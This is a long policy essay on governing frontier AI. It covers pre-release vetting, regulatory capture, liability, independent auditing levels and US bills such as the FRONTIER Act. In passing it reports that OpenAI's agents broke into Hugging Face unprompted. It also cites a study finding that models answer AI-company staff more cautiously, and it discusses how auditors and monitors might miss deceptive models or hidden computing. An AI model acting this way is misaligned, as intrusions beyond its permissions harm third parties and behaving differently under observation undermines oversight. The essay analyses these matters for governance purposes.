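Critics often point to the FDA as a warning. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a public scandal, but patients who suffer because a good drug arrived late will probably never know whom to blame, so reviewers have a reason to be slow. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that Americans got only in 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

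AI developers work much faster than drug companies. Anthropic produced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 by September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A 90-day review of each would have taken about as long as the gap between them, so the government would often have cleared a model just as its successor was ready. Delay also harms safety, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders fix them.

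Sexton responds that operators of critical infrastructure should get access first and that any decision to block a model should have a time limit. The Foundation for American Innovation expects licensed private auditors to compete on speed, since no developer wants a slow one, though developers might also prefer a lenient one. A firm deadline, after which the company could release the model unless the agency gave written reasons, would probably do more to prevent delays than either proposal, and without one the comparison with the FDA is fair.

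However, the lack of formal review didn't prevent delays in 2026. Fable 5 was offline for more than two weeks, and the administration also held up GPT-5.6. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scheduled delay of a formal review and unpredictable delays like these.

### Sacks, Amodei and regulatory capture

On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside audits and evaluators inside AI companies, among other things. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," but he thought they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

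Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

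Sacks has made this charge for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). In August 2026 he warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). FINRA is the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, and Sacks expects a voluntary industry body for AI to become compulsory in the same way.

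Anthropic's main answer is to exempt small companies. A reply in the Code/X Archive, apparently written by Amodei in August, cites the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. It also says that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones, which would help Anthropic's challengers. The Decoder reported that Clark has also defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups.

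In October, Sacks objected to one bill's threshold for which models it would cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks described a draft written by Anthropic that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's, and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

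He is probably right about a fixed threshold, since computing gets cheaper and more companies cross it every year. Congress could solve this by raising the threshold regularly and adding a revenue test. It would also have to specify how much a company can alter another company's model before it counts as the developer. Otherwise, a large bank that customised a model might be regulated as a frontier lab. In the same post, Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so he and Anthropic may disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

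A law that exempted every small developer would protect competition, but it would also exempt any unsafe models those developers release. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and customise. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

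The capture argument seems strongest for open-weight models. A company that offers its model only through its own service can add a filter after a bad test result, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall them. Strict rules could therefore prevent some open releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The danger they describe may be real, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies stand to gain if those models face more scrutiny.

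Motives don't settle much in this debate. Albergotti, a journalist who has covered the industry for years, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. Sacks, who has his own interests as an AI investor, said in March that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology, but that its policies would create moats around the big companies "regardless", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

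People who want regulation share some of his suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf sees this as a reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace.

Supporters also point to industries that do well under safety rules. A columnist in Fortune (2026) did so when Sacks mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. These examples answer the claim that regulation destroys an industry better than the claim that it keeps newcomers out. Aviation is safe and profitable, but two companies make most of the world's large passenger jets.

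### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model can't determine whether its answer will do harm, because that depends on who uses it and how. For example, a phishing email that asks someone to click a link can look just like an honest one. They thought most defences against misuse belonged outside the model, such as in email filters, though they still saw a use for red teaming as an early warning. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also recommends that regulation target use cases and impact.

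If they are right, extra money might do more good in a hospital's security department than at CAISI. Checks on companies that make DNA to order work against a would-be bioterrorist whichever model he uses. Such defences may be the only ones left once anyone can download a dangerous model.

The argument is weaker when nobody intends harm. No user asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. But that case still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's basic claim, because a model running with ChatGPT's normal software could be far less likely to attack. The sensible response is to test a model in each setting where it will run, including inside the company, which would require more testing than anyone does now.

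### Rivals abroad

Trump postponed the May order because "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. In June, Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat American frontier systems on several benchmarks, and Sacks used the result to argue for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

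An American law could cover a Chinese company that sold its model in the United States, but it couldn't stop Americans from downloading a model published abroad. Such a law therefore risks slowing down only the developers who obey it.

How much a review slows a company depends on what the company has to stop doing. If it waits 30 days to launch a model, it loses sales and its customers go without a useful product, but its researchers can keep building the next model. Amodei's proposal would slow that research, because a much stronger model couldn't help build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days. If America's lead over China is close to the four to seven months that UK AISI measured between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks, two or three months is a large part of it. The China objection is therefore stronger against limits on internal use than against testing before release.

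The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* sets out Amodei's two answers. The United States could slow China down by controlling chip exports, stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, and improving security at American companies. It could also make a deal in which both countries tested models before release and limited how much they used AI to speed up AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Kimi K3 makes that less certain. A deal would also need testers whom both governments trusted, so even someone who thinks a deal unlikely has a reason to want a good testing body.

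### Making companies pay for harm

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for an approval process. He argued that product liability and the market already disciplined them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Liability makes a company count other people's losses as its own. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If the company would have to pay for the damage, the risk costs it $10 million on average, so it has a reason to spend up to that much to remove the risk. The company, which knows its model best, decides how to reduce the risk, so no official has to choose the right test.

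Existing American law does this imperfectly. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) points out that victims must usually prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that courts can award punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish and deter) only within narrow limits. Weil proposes strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but extend it, partly by letting courts use a product liability rule that treats some malfunctions as evidence of a fault.

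The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. The AI Act's duties remain in force, so Europe hasn't chosen liability instead of testing, although Constantin presents the change as the choice Sacks favours.

Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The average cost to society is $5 billion, but the average cost to the company's owners is only $500 million, because the company can't lose more than its $500 billion. Even under perfect strict liability, the company has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on preventing the damage.

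Compulsory insurance, which Weil suggests for both training and deployment, would help with part of this. A developer would pay for its risk in advance, and an insurer could charge less for a well-tested model or refuse to cover one it considered too risky. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none from AI catastrophes. A flaw in a popular model could also harm thousands of customers at once, so insurers would cap their payouts, and developers would have little financial reason to worry about losses above the cap. Insurers would also need skilled testers, so this alternative to testing institutions would increase demand for testing.

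Weil proposes punitive damages for uninsurable risks. An essay in Noema explains that because courts can't make a company pay after an uninsurable catastrophe, they should make it pay for the risk once a smaller accident reveals it. In the example above, if the chance of a smaller accident were 1 in 10, damages of $50 billion would give the company the right incentive.

The arithmetic works, but a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened, using evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face breach, where the actual damage was limited. Judges would face the same uncertainty that makes regulators' decisions hard, with less technical help. The catastrophe might also come without any serious accident before it.

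Politicians may also weaken liability once it becomes expensive. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that new technologies, such as Covid vaccines and SpaceX launches, often flourish where the law limits their makers' liability. In November, the White House task force recommended easing liability for companies that disclose AI incidents, which is a small step in that direction, though it has a safety purpose.

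For reasons like these, an article in Lawfare gives liability an important but secondary role, and would probably favor regulation if only one were possible. Amodei wants both, and says that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Sacks also wants to keep product liability, so he and Amodei disagree only over whether it is enough.

The two also work together. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many members tend to become "de facto standards of care". If nearly every leading developer lets CAISI test its models, a court may consider a developer careless for refusing.

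### Who should bear the uncertainty?

Researchers could settle several of these disputes by measuring how long reviews take, what compliance costs a company with 50 employees, and whether start-ups leave a market after a law passes. Neither supporters nor opponents of new institutions have produced much evidence of this kind about frontier AI.

But people who agree on every number could still disagree about what to do in the meantime. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Adam Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat". Under that rule, the public carries the risk until somebody shows that a danger exists. If developers must first show that a model is safe, the delay hurts them and their customers, including people who would have benefited from a medicine the model helped to find.

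Sacks also puts the burden of proof on those who want regulation. He sees "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe but says he is open to seeing more, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In the same interview he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", so he already accepts that AI-enabled hacking is a serious problem. The disagreement is sharper over biological weapons and loss of control, where a clear demonstration of the danger might itself be a disaster.

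One argument for putting more of the burden on developers is that they keep most of the profit from an early release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A company can also launch a delayed model a month later, but nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. Sacks and Thierer could fairly reply that governments rarely abolish agencies either. Congress could meet that objection with a law that closes the new body after a few years unless legislators vote to keep it.

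## Could independent auditors do the work?

Private auditors appeal to people on both sides of this argument because Congress could require outside checks on AI companies without building a large new agency. The fullest plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and 47 co-authors. Auditors would use a company's confidential material to check its safety claims, then publish their conclusions. According to a note on the paper's first page, the co-authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Some of them work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from rising demand for audits.

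### What an auditor would examine

California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks, but Brundage and colleagues don't think publication alone is enough. A full description of a safeguard would help people get around it, some details are trade secrets, and much of the rest is hard for non-specialists to understand. They expect confidential information to matter more over time, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house. An auditor can read confidential information, much as an accountant reads a company's books. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company, so it matters a lot whom the auditor works for.

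They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. The auditor may have examined the safest product while another department runs a riskier model. The company may change the filters or tools around a model after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. A developer may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights open to theft. Even a careful audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

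Auditors would need access to many models, including versions without safeguards, and to records of how the company uses its computing hardware. They would also need incident reports, notes from the meetings where managers decided to release a model, and interviews with staff. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors "need access to people, primarily," and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

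Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on site with company laptops, or by dividing the most sensitive material among several people. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a secure computing system that lets each side keep its information private from the other, but only on small models not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

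Audit findings also go out of date. Under the plan, auditors would review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, review new releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated checks to monitor the live service for changes. A favourable finding would lapse when the company changed something the finding depended on. The plan is much less useful for open-weight models, which the paper mostly leaves aside.

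### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" could mean sending prompts to a model for three weeks or working inside the company for three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The costs below are their rough guesses, which they call very uncertain.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
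| What the auditor can see | Several versions of a model through an outside connection; a few internal documents | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; unredacted safety documents; staff in several departments | All models, training data and decisions | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections |
| Reliance on the company's word | Heavy | Moderate: checks samples, but assumes they are typical and the company is honest | Slight: assumes the monitoring equipment works | Almost none: assumes the company may be cheating |
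| Scope | One AI system | One or more systems and some company practices | Everything the company does | Everything, including whether the hardware is genuine |
| Example of a conclusion | "Three weeks of testing found no evidence of this danger" | "We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its release rules" | "We can see every major training run, and none is hidden" | "The company is keeping to the limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them" |
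| What it could miss | Practice that differs from the documents | Problems outside the samples; skilled fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception | Completely new ways of cheating |
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months | Years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls level 1 the peak of current practice. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The few with more access rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch, and almost nobody saw training data. The paper counts a METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, which might mean those whose systems are within about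 three months of the best.

Since then, METR has had a team at Anthropic with access like an employee's, which looks closer to level 2. The paper lists embedded auditors as one low-tech route to the higher levels. But METR is there by invitation, while a level 3 auditor would have the authority to examine any system or decision.

Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, mainly because it is very hard to prove that a company has left nothing out. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switch off a safety feature in a moment. Auditors could look for large omissions by accounting for all of a company's computing power, but the methods are immature. Cryptographers can prove some facts about a system without revealing the data behind them, but this is still too slow for frontier models. The paper suggested that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level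 4 late that year if major investment began soon. 2027 is now a month away, so the first date looks optimistic.

### One safety claim, checked four times

A developer might claim that it monitors every cybersecurity test it runs on its models. Such a claim would have mattered before the Hugging Face breach.

At level 1, the auditor reads a description of the monitors, gets a written assurance from the company and interviews someone on the security team. That might be enough to find a gap the staff already know about. If the staff wrongly believe the monitors cover everything, the auditor will probably repeat their mistake.

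At level 2, the auditor picks some test runs and looks for each one in the monitors' records. If one run in 20 went unmonitored, a random sample of 30 would include at least one such run 79 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 would do so 95 per cent of the time. However, the company supplies the list of runs, so the audit would miss a team whose tests never got onto it.

At level 3, the auditor compares the list with everything the company's chips did that month. If the listed activities account for only 93 per cent of the computing, somebody has to explain the other 7 per cent. Small tests could still go undetected, since the auditor can only investigate gaps above a certain size.

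At level 4, the auditor assumes the company may have doctored its records. The hardware would produce logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, separate teams would make surprise inspections, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing.

Even then, the auditor would know only that the monitors were on, not whether they would catch a clever model, and deeper access to the company doesn't necessarily help answer that. Krywko describes an August study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who the models seemed to be working for. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. They might respond the same way to an auditor working inside the company.

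Level 2 seems well suited to the failures that became known in 2026, such as OpenAI's unmonitored tests, which a competent outsider could have found by checking samples. The case for levels 3 and 4 rests more on the possibility that companies, or their models, will start to hide things deliberately.

### Licensed auditors or a single industry body?

Two bills from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would create independent verification organisations (IVOs). Sexton describes IVOs as private companies that the government would license to verify developers' safety claims and procedures, and that the developers would pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. OpenAI backs that bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*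 (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Private auditors can pay more than a government office, which would help them recruit. They would also spread power over AI among more institutions, which is attractive after CAISI's experience in 2026. But an administration willing to push out CAISI's director could also threaten to revoke the licence of an auditor it disliked, so the law would need to limit the grounds for revocation and let auditors appeal. Sexton adds that private companies would have more trouble getting classified information than a government agency.

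Congress couldn't neglect CAISI even if IVOs existed, because somebody in government has to be able to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for CAISI with or without IVOs. Aviation provides a warning. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. In surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from managers. An outside auditor would be more independent than those employees, but a regulator without its own experts would be just as poorly placed to notice bad work.

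In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed a single standards body that would test models that companies volunteered up to 30 days before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, and funded by the leading developers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body of this kind, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

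Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured." The objection is fair, but it also applies to IVOs. The Hassabis plan is better in one respect: a developer that dislikes its IVO's findings could hire another the next year, but no single company could dismiss a body that all of them fund. Together, though, the companies could cut its funding, and each would decide which models to submit. FINRA is less dependent on its members. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. Without similar requirements, the AI body would be closer to a trade association that tests models.

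Taylor would rather have CAISI publish a set of open tests alongside the government's classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and methods of tracing AI-generated material. Federal agencies could then ask for results from these tests before buying an AI system. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995. Taylor expects AI companies to supply some of the engineers, so they would have some influence on the plan.

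Brundage and colleagues also like the idea of using government purchases to encourage audits, and would require audits for AI used in areas such as health and defence. Purchasing rules are probably the easiest of these reforms to start, because agencies already set conditions on what they buy. They would do little about a company that doesn't sell to the government.

### When the audited company pays

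Financial auditors have long faced this conflict. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had two reasons to keep Enron happy, and it could end up auditing work it had helped design. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such consulting and created a board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits. The board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking and careless work. In Germany, the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after its auditors approved its accounts for years.

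Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Investors still rely on audited accounts, and nobody seriously proposes going back to unaudited ones. But this record gives little reason to think that AI auditors will be tough simply because they come from outside.

The conflict of interest could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor shouldn't get more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the September accord, and charged them equal fees, would get almost 17 per cent from each. It would need other business to stay under the limit, and if that business was consulting for AI companies, it would have the same conflict Andersen had.

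Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fee is probably a tiny share of its income, so the 15 per cent rule wouldn't be a problem. Accenture may find it harder to keep auditing separate from consulting, which is its main business.

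An auditor can also depend on a company without taking its money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Giving auditors desks inside the company may make this worse. The law professor Lilian Edwards called that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," and Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who enjoy the Friday staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends.

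METR's published work doesn't support the harshest version of this criticism. Its review of Anthropic's risk report, a month after SE Gyges wrote, was more critical than a captured auditor's would usually be. The terms of its access also support its independence. Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But SE Gyges is right about the lack of authority, and changing who pays wouldn't solve that, because the auditor would need a legal right to come back.

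### Who audits the auditors?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks this question about the White House accord, which Desai thinks contains a "giant loophole". Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still the right one, because the accord calls for an independent auditor but does not specify who would judge the auditor's work.

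*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, like the US board that inspects financial auditors. The government would have the final say over its standards. The body could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and it might check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. To keep any one group from controlling it, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint members. Letting several governments appoint members would also give some protection against a hostile White House, but Congress seems unlikely to agree to it.

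Accreditation would start with a basic qualification in AI, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under an accredited lead. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit and would observe a cooling-off period when moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction. The cooling-off period would worsen the shortage of experts, because the people who understand frontier models best have often just left a company that builds them. Under the paper's proposed compromise, recent employees could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit.

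Someone other than the audited company could pay the auditor: insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. The paper doesn't choose among these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. It describes insurers and regulators as the most promising, since an insurer loses money when an auditor understates a risk. That argument is weaker for catastrophes, because insurers would cap their losses.

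A levy looks more promising, provided the companies don't also choose their auditors. Charging each of the accord's six signatories $5 million a year would raise $30 million, three times CAISI's appropriation. If the inspecting body collected the money and assigned the auditors, a developer couldn't choose a lenient one, and an auditor wouldn't lose its next contract for reporting problems.

### Can the companies find enough auditors?

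Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on testing frontier AI for safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. More than 100 of the few hundred worked for UK AISI, so they weren't available for hire. Brundage and colleagues judged that the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels but couldn't meet universal demand for the highest.

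The accord's six signatories have promised to appoint an outside auditor by 31 December. Anthropic has said the most about whom it has chosen. It says that, besides METR and Accenture, it is working with SecureBio on biological risks and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The talks with Hugging Face make some sense, since its security team caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that access matters but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI has its pilot with Apollo. Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing their own audit systems and selecting the evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026).

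Signing six contracts by the end of December shouldn't be hard, because the accord doesn't define an auditor. Anthropic describes the promise as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", and by that description the company has probably kept it already. A company short of time could hire one of the many firms that certify ordinary information security. Such a firm could give useful advice on protecting model weights from theft, but it might know little about how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer.

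Finding people for six serious audits would take longer. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. A team of six can't do this at a company with thousands of employees, so it would have to specialise or bring in subcontractors.

The paper's cost estimate for level 2 also looks low. At the rate the Institute for Progress used for CAISI, $1 million pays for about three people for a year and leaves almost nothing for computing, which was a large expense in METR's brief investigation at OpenAI. The companies could easily afford several times the estimate, so money is less of an obstacle for them than for CAISI. They may still compete with CAISI and UK AISI for the same people.

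Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who often have the technical skills and could do audits alongside their research. Large accounting and consulting firms could provide project managers and experience with confidential records, while small specialist groups do the technical work. Both ideas seem sensible, but neither would produce many experienced auditors by January. The first audits under the accord will probably be closer to level 1 than level 2, except perhaps at Anthropic.

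## Should a government body have the power to block a model?

An auditor can report an alarming finding, but someone else has to decide whether to block the model. No American statute on frontier AI specifies who decides or what evidence they need. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. Several proposals would replace such improvisation with a set procedure.

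Vetting and emergency systems differ most when nobody makes a decision. A vetting system requires permission to launch, so a slow or undecided official keeps the model off the market, whereas an emergency system lets it launch unless someone stops it in time.

### Third Way's case for vetting

Sexton wants every frontier model to have to pass a safety review before release, with any model that fails kept off the market. Americans already vet cars, medicines and nuclear technology this way. Sexton accepts that AI catastrophes are still theoretical, but points out that the abilities that could cause them already exist, especially in hacking.

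The review would cover any company releasing a frontier model in the United States, and reviewers would mainly assess whether the model is safe to release. Testing would continue throughout development and after launch. Reviewers would consult agencies that hold classified information, explain their decisions as openly as they could, and keep the burden light enough for new developers to compete.

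Some of these aims conflict. A decision that rests on classified intelligence is hard to explain in public, and continuous testing costs a small developer more than a single review would. The central question is whether a model is safe, and testers can't confidently say yes. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". In practice, reviewers would look for reasons to block a model and clear it if they found none.

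Sexton is undecided about who should do the vetting. CAISI would be the simpler choice, since it could see classified material and is in the same department as the officials who run export controls. But it might be slow, and it would be more exposed to White House pressure than independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private auditors in the Obernolte and Trahan bills. Under those bills, however, an IVO can't itself block a model.

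Sexton also found that neither bill requires anybody, public or private, to decide before launch whether to block a model. The bills therefore create emergency systems, although supporters often describe them as vetting.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law in June. It would make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

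OpenAI's blueprint would also require regular assessments by CAISI-certified private organisations. These would cover powerful models used inside companies, the monitoring of those models, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The assessments would therefore include some internal activity that a pre-release test would miss.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the plan's weakest point on catastrophes is that it includes no power to block a model, since neither publishing a warning nor paying damages afterwards would undo a catastrophe. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could also launch without penalty, so Khan points out that the requirement would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. A developer that knew CAISI was already testing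 two rivals' models could choose that moment to submit its own. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems better, provided that CAISI can use it only once per model. Otherwise an underfunded agency could delay releases indefinitely.

Khan also questions why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. At that pace, five developers would produce about 30 models a year, and if each test took 30 days, two or three tests would be running at any time. With ten people on each test, CAISI would need about 25 testers, which is most of its present staff but well within what the Institute for Progress proposed. The government could probably test finished models itself, but year-round monitoring of what companies do internally would take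 many more people.

By contrast, Anthropic's June framework, as Khan describes it, proposed testing along the lines of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei argues that the government should also be able to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside checks, and the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

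The power to block training would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. But it is harder to use well, because officials would have to predict what a training run will produce, without a finished model to run. They would also have to know that the run was happening, which is a good reason to put evaluators inside the company first.

### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

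Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. Under the draft, IVOs would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year, and if one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

The draft met opposition over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written. Most Democrats also found the preemption too broad, which Transformer says left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)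 also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some details of the July version may have changed.

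The July bill moved the power to stop a model from the courts to the Commerce Secretary. It also narrowed the preemption, which helped win over the Foundation for American Innovation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft's list of reportable incidents left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill includes them, and it also lists "loss of control" without requiring that anyone was hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which California officials decided fell below their state's threshold.

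The bill sorts developers into three tiers. All of them have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | More than $50m | At least $1bn | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor |
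| Very large | More than $5bn | At least $10bn | Also hire an IVO, which can see unredacted records at any time |

The IVO has to assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 1 in 200, the expected damage is $50 billion and the model fails. Today's tests can't reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The benefits may also go to different people from those who bear the risk.

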